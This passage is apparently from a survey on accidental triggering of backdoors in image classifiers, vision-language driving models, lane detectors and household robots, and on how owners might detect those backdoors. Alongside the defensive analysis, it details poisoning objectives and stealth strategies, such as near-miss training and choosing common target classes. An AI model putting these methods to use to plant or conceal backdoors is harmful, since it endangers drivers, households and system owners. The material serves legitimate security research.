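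A prompt's similarity to the trigger only roughly predicts whether it will set off these backdoors. Chen, Jiang and colleagues measured that similarity with the model's own text encoder. On version 1.5, prompts missing the object and prompts missing the scene had almost the same average similarity, 0.72 and 0.73, but those missing the object set off the backdoor 3.0% of the time and those missing the scene 17.8%. The backdoor depended more on the object than on the scene. If image backdoors behave similarly, an attacker can't predict from overall similarity which lookalikes will cause accidental activations.

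### Colours and mismatched questions

Colour was a particularly unreliable basis for a trigger in *BadSem*, an attack on vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a mismatch between the question and the picture as the trigger. If someone asks about a red curtain and the curtain in the picture is white, the model gives the attacker's answer. If the curtain is red, it should answer normally. Neither the word "red" nor the white curtain triggers the backdoor by itself, so the attack also requires two features at once.

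They built some backdoors to respond to a mismatch in colour between the question and the picture, and others to a mismatch in object, such as a question about a dog with a picture of a cat. They created the mismatches by changing the question or editing the picture. The table shows how often questions that were supposed to match their pictures set off the backdoor, averaged over the four models and two question collections they tested. Models without a backdoor never gave the attacker's answer.

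| Kind of mismatch | How it was made | Average false triggers | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Changed question | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Object | Edited picture | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Colour | Changed question | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Colour | Edited picture | 2.7% | 6.8% |

Colour backdoors produced at least six times as many false triggers as object backdoors on average. One possible reason is that colours have no sharp boundaries, so the model confuses them more easily than objects such as dogs and cats. A dark red bus in the shade might look brown to the model, and a question that calls it red would then seem wrong.

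Some of these false triggers may have been correct activations. Zhong and colleagues collected the matching questions by searching for colour words, and their description doesn't mention checking that the colour was right. The collection could therefore include questions like "Is the bus red?" about a blue bus, where the answer is no. Those are real mismatches, which the attacker intended to trigger the backdoor.

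Outside a test, people would create such mismatches themselves. Zhong and colleagues mention children who call every tablet an iPad, colour-blind people who name the wrong colour, and shoppers who confuse pork with beef. These mistakes would activate the backdoor by coincidence, so no penalty on near-misses would prevent it. Zhong and colleagues don't estimate how common such activations are.

The researchers then added more correctly matched questions and pictures to the training data. In one model, LLaVA, this cut the colour backdoor's false trigger rate from over 4% to under 0.5%. Backdoors made with changed questions still worked nearly 100% of the time. Those made with edited pictures, which had the most false triggers to begin with, lost up to about five percentage points of attack success.

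The extra examples covered only matching pairs. A backdoor trained on one kind of mismatch also fired on 0.8% to 20.8% of mismatches of the other kind, depending on the model and the data. The attacker might not mind these activations, but the mismatches somewhat resemble the trigger, and they set off the backdoor more often than matching pairs usually did.

### Blurred, compressed and noisy pictures

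A trigger that works only in sharp photographs is of little use against a system with a cheap camera. In tests with real objects, the bandana and sunglasses backdoors kept activating on blurred, compressed and noisy pictures.

Wenger and colleagues ran the same tests on all their other triggers except the earrings. For some of these smaller objects, attack success and clean accuracy declined together as the pictures got worse. In patch experiments, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues found that trigger size influenced attack success more than the number of poisoned examples did.

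In the threshold model, poor image quality can increase false triggers as well as reduce attack success. Suppose the gap is three standard deviations and the threshold gives 95% attack success on good pictures. If a bad camera doubles the spread of both sets of scores and leaves their means unchanged, attack success falls to about 79% and false triggers rise from 9% to 25%. Real damage would probably shift the means as well, so the rates could move in a different direction.

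Narrowing a backdoor to avoid accidental activation could also make it more fragile. In the example with cloth and print, the original model got 9 of its 10 points from the cloth, which is still visible in a badly blurred picture. The model trained on other bandanas got all 10 from the print. If the attacker's bandana were so far away that blur removed more than half of the print's contribution, the narrowed backdoor would stop firing, while the original would hardly change.

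This prediction comes from invented numbers, and the published tests don't settle it. Wenger and colleagues report the damaged-picture tests for the original backdoors, not for the models retrained with five extra bandanas. They also damaged pictures of the triggers and of clean faces, but not of the 26 accessories. A blurred headband might set off a bandana backdoor more often than a sharp one, because blur removes details that distinguish headbands from bandanas. It might also do so less often, because the model can no longer detect the cloth.

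## False triggers in driving and household-robot models

In the face and hair-colour experiments, the model labelled separate photographs, and an accidental activation produced one wrong label. Cars and household robots process a continuous stream of camera frames and act on the model's output. A backdoor therefore has many more chances to fire by accident, and each firing can move a vehicle or a robot arm.

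### How small rates add up over a drive

A driving model that recommends an action once a second would make 3,600 recommendations an hour, so a false-trigger rate of 0.3% per frame would produce about 11 accidental activations. With one recommendation every ten seconds, the same rate would produce about one an hour. In the systems that Ni and colleagues describe, the vision-language model makes only the high-level decisions, and a conventional planning module turns them into control signals at a higher frequency, so the model may make recommendations much less often than the camera takes pictures.

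A designer could make the car act on a recommendation only if the model repeats it. This would remove isolated trigger-free activations more effectively than those caused by coincidental triggers or lookalikes. If each frame had an independent 0.3% chance of a misfire, two in a row would occur about once in 31 hours at one recommendation a second. But successive frames look alike, so if a roadside cone that stays in view for several seconds sets off the backdoor once, it will probably do so again.

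As a car or robot moves, its model also receives images of the same object from many distances and angles. If a lookalike sets off the backdoor in 9% of pictures, as in one case of the threshold model, it has about a 60% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent views. Views of the same object resemble each other, so the true chance would be lower.

### Five roadside objects

Ni and colleagues used five triggers that a car might meet: a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant. They took 3,000 front-camera frames and used an image-editing model to add the object to each, with instructions such as "Add a traffic cone in the street". A language model then rewrote the driving advice for each frame to recommend sudden braking or acceleration. The researchers trained two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, on the original and edited frames.

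The backdoors fired on 57% to 90% of held-out frames with the object added in the same way. The table gives the false attack rates on the 1,000 unedited frames.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, brake | LLaVA-1.5, accelerate | MiniGPT-4, brake | MiniGPT-4, accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Balloon | 0.3% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Football | 1.1% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
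| Rose | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Fire hydrant | 0.9% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

The MiniGPT-4 models recommended sudden braking on 2.3% to 3.5% of frames whichever object was the trigger, but almost never recommended sudden acceleration. The model may sometimes recommend braking anyway, perhaps sensibly, or training on so many braking replies may have made it more likely to recommend braking in general. These explanations are likelier than objects resembling the trigger causing the misfires, because the rates should then differ between roses and fire hydrants, and mistaken recommendations to accelerate should be more common.

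The results for LLaVA-1.5 are clearer evidence of accidental activation. Its backdoors for sudden acceleration, which is rarely appropriate, misfired on 1.4% of frames on average. At one recommendation a second, that rate would produce about 50 accidental accelerations an hour.

Differences of one percentage point in false attack rate between triggers may mean little. Ni and colleagues report the combination of balloon and acceleration on LLaVA-1.5 twice. In their main comparison, the false attack rate is 1.1% (11 frames) and attack success is 89.5%. In a comparison of training methods, the figures are 0.3% (3 frames) and 83.3%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which could come from separate training runs.

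Standard tests of general ability would not have revealed these misfires. The backdoored LLaVA-1.5 models scored within half a percentage point of the original model on two visual question-answering benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't cover driving, so a model that recommends accelerating at the wrong moment can still answer the questions correctly.

### Whether the benign frames contained real cones

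Some of the 1,000 frames may show real cones, and Ni and colleagues don't mention removing those frames. LLaVA-1.5's 3.7% rate for cones and braking, the highest in the table, is what we would expect if real cones had set off the backdoor.

With a cone as the trigger, MiniGPT-4 recommended acceleration on 66.8% of frames with an edited-in cone but on none of the 1,000 unedited frames. If real cones had worked as well as edited ones, three frames containing them would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one false activation. Either hardly any of the 1,000 frames showed a cone, or the real ones did not trigger the backdoor.

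The training method makes the second possibility plausible. Any original frame that already showed a cone stayed in the training data with its normal driving advice, which would teach the model to ignore real cones of that kind. In the edited copies, the image-editing model drew the cone, possibly leaving small traces. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that these pictures lack realism. A model could fit both the original and the edited frames by responding to the way the editor draws a cone.

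LLaVA-1.5 didn't depend on such traces alone. The researchers tested it on 25 photographs of real cones, 25 of real footballs and 100 of people holding red balloons, and it gave the attacker's answer on 65% to 92% of them, depending on the object and the action. They didn't report this test for MiniGPT-4, so we can't tell from its rate of 0.0% whether it would ignore the cones around roadworks or accelerate towards them.

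Sorting the 1,000 frames by whether a cone is visible, and giving a rate for each group, would settle the question.

### Paired frames and varied replies

The low rates in the table depend on two features of the training, and Ni and colleagues measured what happened without each. The first is that every edited frame comes with its original, which keeps its normal advice. The objective weights the two sets with a factor α:

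$$\mathcal{L}=-\alpha\sum_{\text{edited}}\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid\hat x)\;-\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{original}}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $\hat x$ is an edited frame and $\hat y$ the attacker's reply, while *x* is the original frame and *y* its normal reply. Both $\hat x$ and *x* also include the same driving instruction. The second feature is the rewriting of each reply. Without it, every edited frame would receive the same sentence, such as one saying that the safe action is to accelerate because there is a football in the image.

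Each cell below gives attack success followed by the false attack rate, for LLaVA-1.5.

| Trigger and action | Both features | One fixed reply | No original frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, brake | 70.5% / 1.1% | 95.0% / 64.7% | 100% / 100% |
| Football, accelerate | 65.2% / 0.5% | 97.3% / 82.7% | 100% / 100% |
| Balloon, brake | 80.4% / 0.3% | 96.2% / 34.9% | 98.4% / 96.3% |
| Balloon, accelerate | 83.3% / 0.3% | 96.1% / 37.6% | 99.9% / 99.9% |

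The model trained without the original frames can minimise its loss by always recommending the attacker's action, and it does so almost every time. The federated-learning model that labelled most inputs as birds failed in the same way. Judged by attack success alone, the model trained without the original frames would seem the best of the three.

The fixed reply did almost as much damage in the football models, even though the original frames were still in the training data. Ni and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to one simple sentence and then produces it whether or not the object is there. Rewriting changes only the recommended action and keeps the description of each scene, so the model still has to use the picture to predict the rest of the reply.

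The fixed reply had higher attack success, but not because the model recognised the trigger better. For football and acceleration, the gap in the threshold model between frames with and without the object was about one standard deviation with a fixed reply and about three with both features. Values of α from 1/6 to 2/3 gave a good balance, while 5/6 and 1, which leave little or no weight on the original frames, caused many false attacks.

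However, these frames include no deliberate near-misses, and neither do the paired faces with and without sunglasses, so a rule that responds to any round object on the road would fit most of the football pairs.

### Cones, mud and lane markings

Traffic cones are an even more awkward trigger for lane detectors, because road crews often put them where lanes have moved. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in four lane detectors, triggered by a traffic cone or a patch of brown mud on the road. When the trigger appears, the detector loses the lanes, shifts them sideways by 60 pixels or rotates them by 9 degrees. In their main experiments, they poisoned 10% of the training images and used an image generator to draw the triggers.

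To avoid accidental activation, the researchers controlled how the triggers looked instead of adding near-miss examples. They compared patches with LPIPS, a score based on how differently two images activate a trained network, where a lower score means the images look more alike. To keep the triggers similar to one another and distinct from the background, they required each new trigger to score below 0.15 against the triggers already in use and above 0.15 against a set of trigger-like patterns from the clean pictures. They had few such patterns to compare against, since they found no mud-like textures in the clean data and only 129 pictures with cone-like shapes.

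Liao and colleagues report a false positive rate "as low as 8.2%" on benign data such as TuSimple, a collection of highway pictures. They don't make clear whether this is the share of pictures on which the detector moved or lost the lanes, or the share of benign patterns that the similarity test wrongly matched to triggers.

The accuracy figures suggest that the 8.2% describes the similarity test. A 60-pixel shift is three times the permitted error, so a detector that misfired on 8.2% of clean pictures would get nearly every lane point in them wrong and lose about 8 points of accuracy. The poisoned detectors lost between 0.1 and 1.5 points on TuSimple. Those figures are for the mud trigger, and cones might cause more misfires. But TuSimple has about 6,300 pictures, so even if all 129 cone-like shapes were in it, they would appear in only about 2% of them. If the 8.2% does describe the similarity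 test, the detectors' false-trigger rate is unmeasured, though the loss of accuracy suggests it was below about 2% for mud.

The similarity test cannot prevent coincidental activation on real roads. Liao and colleagues placed two kinds of cone, with different shapes and colours, on closed roads and photographed them by day and night. The attack success rate, measured by lane points that moved as intended, was 57% over 100 pictures of cones and 62% over 50 pictures of real mud. A backdoor that tolerates different cones in different light is likely to respond to a road crew's cones as well. Roadworks can keep cones in view for minutes, so the rarity of cones in the training data doesn't protect a driver passing through them.

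Liao and colleagues call false positives inevitable for any backdoor in open-world use and say they prioritise a high attack success rate with realistic triggers. The usual remedy is to add correctly labelled pictures of other cones to the training data, but this would probably remove the tolerance that made the backdoor work on closed roads.

### Conditions that change from frame to frame

An attacker could choose a rarer trigger than a traffic cone. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti in the scene and cross-lingual text as triggers. It reports an average false positive rate of 0.19% on the smaller of two driving models and 0.00% on the larger, with average attack success of 86.67% and 90.00%. The false positive rates would reflect accidental activation by other people's graffiti only if the benign scenes included some.

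*CIS-BA* (2025) describes an object-detector backdoor triggered by the relative positions of two objects. Neither object triggers it alone, which should make accidental activation rarer. But relative position changes continuously as objects move, so a video can come close to the triggering arrangement without matching it.

In three videos, the false trigger rate on frames that did not meet the condition was between 0.47% and 3.92%, depending on the video and the detector. In the video with the most unusual results, both the false triggers and the missed attacks occurred when the objects were close to the edge of the permitted range. At 30 frames a second, a minute of footage like this that never met the condition would contain between 8 and 71 false triggers. They would probably come in bursts as the objects crossed the boundary, so there would be fewer separate incidents.

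Near-miss training could sharpen this boundary but is unlikely to make it exact. A detector estimates positions with some error, so it can fail to distinguish two objects just outside the range from two just inside. Any trigger based on distance, angle or degree of colour would have the same problem.

### Knives and vases in simulated homes

Household robots work among the objects that attackers are likely to choose as triggers. In simulated homes tested by Zhan and colleagues, a backdoored robot that sees the trigger picks it up, then puts it on the sofa if it is a knife or drops it on the floor if it is a vase. Successful attacks took nine steps on average, so an accidental activation can produce a sequence of unwanted actions.

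The researchers first tried ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples. The normal examples came from scenes without the trigger object, a knife or a vase, and the attack examples began at the first frame that showed it. This produced many false triggers when neither object was in view. They then added a second stage of training on pairs of scenes that differed only in whether the object was present.

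| Model and trigger | False triggers, ordinary fine-tuning | False triggers, with paired scenes | Attack success, ordinary fine-tuning | Attack success, with paired scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, knife | 7.0% | 0% | 47.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2-VL, vase | 22.5% | 0% | 40.2% | 59.2% |
| InternVL3, knife | 50.0% | 0% | 46.5% | 74.1% |
| InternVL3, vase | 81.3% | 0% | 69.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o, knife | 10.0% | Not tried | 32.4% | Not tried |
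| GPT-4o, vase | 19.5% | Not tried | 55.8% | Not tried |

The last two models have no result for paired scenes because OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't support that kind of training with images.

The ordinary training data allowed the model to fit the attack examples without recognising the object. Those examples came from only six scenes in the knife simulator, and each began partway through a task. A model could associate the attack with a familiar room or a certain point in a task, much as the earring models seem to have associated the target's name with faces. Zhan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the second stage of their training would correct such a problem.

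To make a pair, they took the first frame in which the knife appeared, removed the knife from the scene and repeated the robot's earlier actions. This gave a second frame with the same history and no knife. They then trained the model to prefer the attacker's action on the first frame and the normal action on the second. Let $r(a)$ be the change in the log-probability of an action *a* since the first stage:

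$$r(a)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h,v)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h,v)$$

The second stage minimises

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,r(a^w)-r(a^l)\,]\bigr)-\frac{\alpha}{|a^w|}\log\pi_\theta(a^w\mid h,v).$$

In these formulas, *v* is the frame, *h* is the history, $a^w$ is the preferred action, $a^l$ is the rejected one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the first stage. The logistic function σ maps the difference in brackets to a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the model must separate the two actions. The first term falls when training makes the preferred action more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were in the frozen copy. The last term, divided by the length of the action's text, keeps the preferred action itself probable, so that the model doesn't drift away from sensible outputs.

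The two frames in a pair share the same history and room, so a model that uses either to decide will get one frame wrong. The false triggering rate fell to 0% in both open models and both simulators, and attack success rose. In the text-to-image experiments, by contrast, near-miss training lowered attack success, though only when the penalty was strong. In an ablation with the knife, Qwen2-VL trained on the pairs without the first stage still had no false triggers, but it completed only 3% to 4% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 18% after both stages.

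False triggers also interfered with normal tasks. In scenes without the object, the two open models completed 10% to 17% of their tasks after ordinary fine-tuning on mixed data, compared with 17% to 32% for versions trained only on normal examples. With the paired scenes, they completed 18% to 34%.

After ordinary fine-tuning, all three models misfired more often with the vase than with the knife, but two features of the experiments make this comparison hard to interpret. The knife simulator draws labelled boxes around relevant objects in the camera image, which Zhan and colleagues acknowledge makes the trigger easier to detect. InternVL3's vase training also included as many attack steps as normal ones, while the other open-model runs included at most half as many attack steps as normal ones. This may have contributed to InternVL3's misfire rate of 81.3% with the vase, by far the highest.

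### Ordinary kitchens contain knives

The 0% applies only to scenes without the trigger object. When the trigger is a household knife, leaving out scenes that contain it matters more than the small number of test runs, because a robot that cooks or clears tables will see knives every day.

Other experiments by Zhan and colleagues suggest that the trigger is in effect any vase, and probably any knife. Their training scenes had knives in likely places, such as on kitchen and living-room tables. They then put knives in bathrooms, gardens, supermarkets, garages and hallways, in five new scenes with 27 tasks, and the backdoor still fired 92.3% of the time. In the vase simulator, the backdoor also fired when only part of a vase was visible and when vases with different appearances stood in the room.

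Suppose a knife comes into view during five of the tasks that a robot with the Qwen2-VL knife backdoor performs each day. At an attack success rate of 77.9%, the robot would put a knife on the sofa about four times a day. Its false triggering rate, as Zhan and colleagues define it, would still be 0%. The number of knife sightings is invented, but almost any plausible number gives a similar result.

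Whether these activations count as accidents depends on what the attacker wants. Zhan and colleagues assume that he publishes the backdoored model online and that strangers download it for their own robots. If he never enters their homes, only their own knives can set off the attack, and he would presumably welcome every activation. For an attacker who wants to choose the moment, say by leaving a particular object in a particular house, the same activations would be accidents.

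An attacker who wants only one particular knife to trigger the backdoor could add training scenes in which other knives lie on the counter and the robot carries on working. Zhan and colleagues collected their normal examples in environments without the trigger object, so a model trained on their data never sees a harmless knife. From pairs of scenes with and without the knife, it learns to distinguish a knife from an empty table, which is much easier than distinguishing one knife from another.

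The researchers ran all these tests in simulation, citing cost, safety and reproducibility. A robot in a real kitchen would also encounter reflections, clutter and half-hidden cutlery, and their effect on the false triggering rate is unknown.

### Mugs and other objects on the workbench

Some newer robot models turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, without first writing out a plan. *BadVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor in such models that a red mug can trigger, while the robot's success rate on clean inputs stays close to that of the original model. In tests with artificial patches, the trigger's position made almost no difference to attack success. If the same is true of the mug, someone could accidentally trigger the attack by leaving a red mug anywhere on the workbench, and tests without a mug would not reveal this.

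*FlowHijack* (2026) proposes triggers that fit the robot's surroundings, such as a common background object or the state of an object, because people are less likely to notice them. Such triggers are also more likely to appear without an attacker placing them. If the trigger were an open drawer, for example, the backdoor could fire whenever someone put away the cutlery.

Requiring a second condition that bystanders don't control could reduce accidental activation. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) combines an altered reading of the robot's arm position with digital noise in the camera image. Half of the noise pattern alone set off the attack on at most 4% of frames in a cube-sorting task, but incomplete triggers set it off on 46% of frames in a second task.

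The most suitable test design for lookalikes comes from *FlipVLA* (2026), an attack that plants its backdoor by flipping bits in a robot model. Each test scene has one version with the trigger and another with distractors in the same place. Distractors are irrelevant objects that may share the trigger's colour or shape. A robot that reacts to anything red on the table would fail this test, though it could pass tests with an empty table.

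## Whether accidental activation exposes the backdoor

Accidental activation can cause mistakes that somebody could notice, such as a camera logging a visitor under the wrong name or a robot bringing its owner a bread knife by mistake. Wenger and colleagues see this as a danger to the attacker, because false positives could make a model's owner suspicious, even during training or validation (the test on held-out pictures before the model goes into use). The owner might then look for the backdoor and remove it.

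The studies measured how often backdoors fired by accident, not whether anyone would notice, so the claim that accidental activation exposes a backdoor is untested. For that to happen, the backdoor has to fire by accident, somebody has to record the answer as an error, somebody has to see that several such errors are related, and the owner has to conclude that an attacker caused them. If each step had an even chance, the attack would be discovered about 6% of the time. But a busy camera gives the first two steps thousands of chances a day, while an owner who has blamed the errors on poor training data may never reconsider.

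### Validation pictures with and without the trigger

If 0.1% of ordinary pictures contain the trigger, the chance that *n* random pictures include at least one is $1-0.999^n$, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 pictures. A validation set of that size would contain three trigger pictures on average. If the model got all three wrong, its accuracy would fall by 0.1 percentage points, which would be easy to miss.

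Lookalikes turn up much sooner. In the camera example, 2% of pictures contain a lookalike and half of those set off the backdoor, so about 300 random pictures give a 95% chance that a lookalike sets it off at least once. A set of 3,000 would produce about 36 accidental firings, 30 of them on lookalikes.

These figures hold only if the owner draws validation pictures from the camera's own stream, but more often the pictures come from the same source as the training set. Wenger and colleagues held back a fifth of their clean photographs, about 107, and nobody in them wore the trigger. Even if bandanas had appeared by chance in 0.1% of the photographs, a set that small would have had only about a 10% chance of including one.

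An owner who doesn't know about the attack might also split the poisoned collection into training and validation parts. With the mixture used in the bandana experiments, a quarter of the validation pictures would then show people in bandanas under Ben's name. The model would label them "Ben", and each label would count as correct. Only someone who looked at the pictures would see that most of these people aren't Ben.

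Training gives little sign of the backdoor either. Wenger and colleagues found that, at several learning rates, loss on clean pictures fell much the same way in a model with a sunglasses backdoor as in one without a backdoor.

Unlike other accidental activation, trigger-free activation shows up in validation sets that contain neither the trigger nor a lookalike. The earring models lost so much clean accuracy that an owner expecting a score near 100% would look for a cause. But an attacker who trains his own copy of the model can find such a failure first and choose a different trigger.

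### Mistakes that nobody records

Unlike validation pictures, most pictures in daily use have no true labels. When the system logs "Ben", there is no other record of who was standing there. Abbasi and colleagues list limited access to trusted clean data among the practical constraints on defenders.

Without true labels, an error is recorded only if someone complains about it. An employee marked absent because the system logged her as Ben will probably complain, but a visitor let onto a floor because the system took him for Ben has no reason to. If one accidental firing in a thousand led to a complaint, the system in the camera example would generate about one complaint a day, all involving the same wrong name. A backdoor that fired only on the real trigger would generate about three a month.

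Dao and colleagues account for this concern by measuring a "suspicion rate". This is the share of pictures the model assigns to the target when anyone other than the source (the person meant to set off the backdoor) wears the trigger. They consider it more important than the rate for lookalike triggers worn by the source. The terms they added to the attacker's objective lowered the suspicion rate.

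| Trigger | Suspicion rate before | Suspicion rate after | Lookalikes on the source, before | Lookalikes on the source, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 13.9% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fake beard | 12.5% | 3.9% | 50.8% | 49.7% |

Attack success stayed at 97.5% for the sunglasses and 98.7% for the beard, so reducing accidental activations by uninvolved people did not measurably weaken the attack. The beard backdoor still fired on half of the lookalikes, but only when the source wore them, and the source is the attacker or an accomplice who won't report anything. Whether accidental activations expose a backdoor therefore depends less on how many there are than on who triggers them.

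People can see the mistakes of cars and robots without any labels, but a mistake has to stand out from the machine's ordinary failures. The backdoored household robots described earlier failed at most of their ordinary tasks, so an owner might not be suspicious of a knife on the sofa. It would be far more conspicuous if the robot usually got everything right.

An owner can also create a record by checking a random sample by hand. In the camera example, 500 pictures would include about six accidental firings. If the model were otherwise 98% accurate, the sample would also include about ten ordinary mistakes. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the 999 wrong labels, there would be only about a 4% chance that any two shared a label, so six errors with the same label would be obvious. At half a minute per picture, the check would take about four hours. If the attacker had trained the backdoor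 to ignore most lookalikes, the sample would include only one or two firings, and the owner would need to check about 2,000 pictures to find six.

### Counting how often the model gives each label

Some patterns can be seen without true labels, by counting how often the model gives each answer. If the 100,000 innocent pictures a day were spread evenly over 1,000 classes, each class would normally receive 100. The 1,196 accidental firings would raise the target class's count to about 1,296, thirteen times the usual number, while lowering overall accuracy by only about 1.2 points.

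The next table compares this with less active backdoors and with a model that has only ten classes. In the ten-class model, a tenth of the accidental activations occur on images that already belong to the target class, so they don't add to its count.

| Accidental firings a day | Accuracy lost, 1,000 classes | Target's count, 1,000 classes | Target's count, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
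| 98 (real trigger only) | 0.1 points | 198 | 10,088 |
| 296 (few lookalikes) | 0.3 points | 396 | 10,266 |
| 1,196 (original example) | 1.2 points | 1,296 | 11,076 |

With 1,000 classes, the target's daily count of 100 would vary by about 10 by chance, so even the most specific backdoor would stand out by adding 88. With ten classes, the count would vary by about 95, enough to hide the same 88. Real traffic also varies with weekdays and weather, which would hide larger increases. An attacker who wants to keep the backdoor secret would therefore do better to target a common class.

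Abbasi and colleagues treat a small loss of clean accuracy as a sign that an attack is stealthy. By that standard, an attack with a 1.2-point loss would look fairly stealthy, even though the count of a single label had risen thirteenfold.

To spot an inflated count, the owner must know what count to expect. If the backdoor was in the model from the start, he has only ever seen a count of 1,296 for that class, so he won't see a sudden rise. In an office with 1,000 employees, he could still notice that Ben appears to pass the camera thirteen times as often as anyone else. But a service that sorts holiday photographs may receive a thousand beaches for every accordion, so a class with thirteen times the average count wouldn't seem odd.

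Once somebody looks, the pattern is easy to see. Of a dozen pictures that the office system had labelled "Ben", about eleven would show other people, and nine of those would be wearing something like a bandana. Only about one would be wearing the attacker's bandana. The lookalikes draw attention to the label, but they also wrongly suggest that the model has trouble with hats.

### Grouping errors by what the pictures have in common

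Software can do some of this looking. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical method for finding conditions under which a classifier fails. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors (also called trojans) that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020.

The method takes pictures of a single true class and divides them into two groups by some attribute that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the time of day. If the model gets a share *p* of the *n* pictures in one group wrong and a share *p′* of the *n′* pictures in the other, the score is

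$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}},$$

where $p^*$ is the share of errors in both groups together. The numerator is the difference between the two error rates. The denominator is roughly how large a difference chance would produce, so a small group needs a bigger difference to earn a high score.

Reese and colleagues tried this on a model that nobody had attacked, which sorted satellite images into about 60 types of place, such as airports and hospitals, with 67% accuracy. Each image came with the time, month, location and cloud cover, and they split each attribute in many ways. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 when they compared images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all others, and −15.5 for one band of longitude.

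Trying many splits produces some high scores by luck. The ranges allow up to about 1,900 splits per class, or about 116,000 in all, but the probability that chance would produce even one score beyond ±5 among them is at most about 7%. The military scores are far beyond ±5, so the model really did fail more often under some conditions than others.

A backdoor should also show up as an attribute that raises the error rate. In a hand-checked sample of 500 pictures from the camera example, about ten people would be wearing lookalikes. The model would misname five of them, compared with about ten of the other 490, which gives a score of almost 9.

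The bandana itself would be much harder to confirm. Reese and colleagues require at least five errors and five correct answers in each group, because the test is unreliable with fewer. If a backdoor fires on 98% of trigger pictures, the model gets only one in 50 right, so meeting this requirement would take about 250 trigger pictures, or 250,000 labelled pictures if 0.1% contain the trigger. A more reliable backdoor would take even more pictures to confirm. A test designed for small counts would avoid the problem, since nine errors in ten pictures is already striking when the model normally gets one in 50 wrong. The rule also applies within one true class, so an owner with many classes would have to pool them.

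The method of Reese and colleagues also relies on the analyst to list the attributes to check. Satellite images come with a record of the hour and the cloud cover, but a photograph of a face has no field for headwear, so the analyst would have to include hats before the method could find that they matter. Reese and colleagues call the work exploratory, and the model they tested had no planted backdoor, so the study doesn't show how well the method would expose one.

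### An attack or a biased dataset

An owner who sees the model label people in hats as "Ben" still has to work out why. The earlier search for trigger-like patterns in normally trained networks suggests that models make similar mistakes without being attacked. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grass. They conclude that these weaknesses make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear.

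How much an odd pattern should worry the owner depends on how common each explanation is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a pattern like the one with hats appears in 90% of backdoored models and 5% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the models with such a pattern would have a backdoor. As long as attacks are rare, a harmless cause in the training data remains more likely, unless the owner has more specific evidence.

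An accidental activation shows the owner which of 1,000 folders of training pictures to open, and those pictures can show whether the cause is a backdoor or ordinary bias. In the bandana experiments, Ben's folder would contain roughly 185 pictures, and if the volunteers contributed equally, about 130 would show somebody else in a bandana. Ordinary bias doesn't explain 130 mislabelled photographs of people in the same headgear. Even in the much smaller attack of Chen and colleagues, with 57 poisoned examples, about one picture in nine in the target's folder would show the wrong person.

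But not every owner has the folders. Reese and colleagues point out that many organisations get their models from outside suppliers or public repositories and can see little or nothing of the original training data. And in the clean-label attack of Dao and colleagues, the target's folder contains only photographs of the target, some with slight changes to the pixels, and none of them shows the trigger.

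An owner who settles on the wrong explanation may even help the attacker. The usual fix for a model that confuses hats with Ben is to retrain it with added, correctly labelled pictures of people in hats. If the poisoned pictures are still in the training data, this is almost exactly what Wenger and colleagues did when they added photographs of other bandanas to reduce false positives. Complaints would become rarer, but the backdoor would probably still work on the attacker's bandana. Retraining would weaken the backdoor only if the new pictures happened to include that bandana.

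### Finding the trigger from the model's behaviour

An owner who does suspect an attack can search the model for its trigger. Off-the-shelf scanners may falsely reassure him, since four standard defences did poorly against the object triggers used by Wenger and colleagues. Raj and colleagues designed a search for triggers that people could wear, which needs only unpoisoned pictures of faces and a collection of pictures of accessories.

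The first stage looks for a change *v* that turns any face into the target when added to the photograph:

$$\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(t,f(x+v))+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TV}}(v)+\lambda_2\lVert v\rVert_1\bigr]$$

Here *x* is a clean face, *f* the network and *t* the target's name. The first term falls as the network becomes more confident that the altered face is the target. The second penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and the third penalises the total change, which keeps *v* from spreading over the whole picture. The result is usually a coloured smudge that no one could wear.

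In the second stage, the program slides each accessory over the smudge at several sizes to find the best match. It then pastes the accessory onto clean faces at that place and size and counts how many the model identifies as the target. The accessories with the highest counts are the suspected triggers. Raj and colleagues compared this with a brute-force search, which pastes every accessory at many places and sizes without using the smudge.

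The table shows how often the right kind of accessory, in the right colour, was among the top five suspects.

| Trigger and collection searched | Guided search | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| One accessory, 50 candidates | 74% | 56% |
| One accessory, 50 candidates and 101 other objects | 68% | 38% |
| Two accessories together | 20% | 0% |

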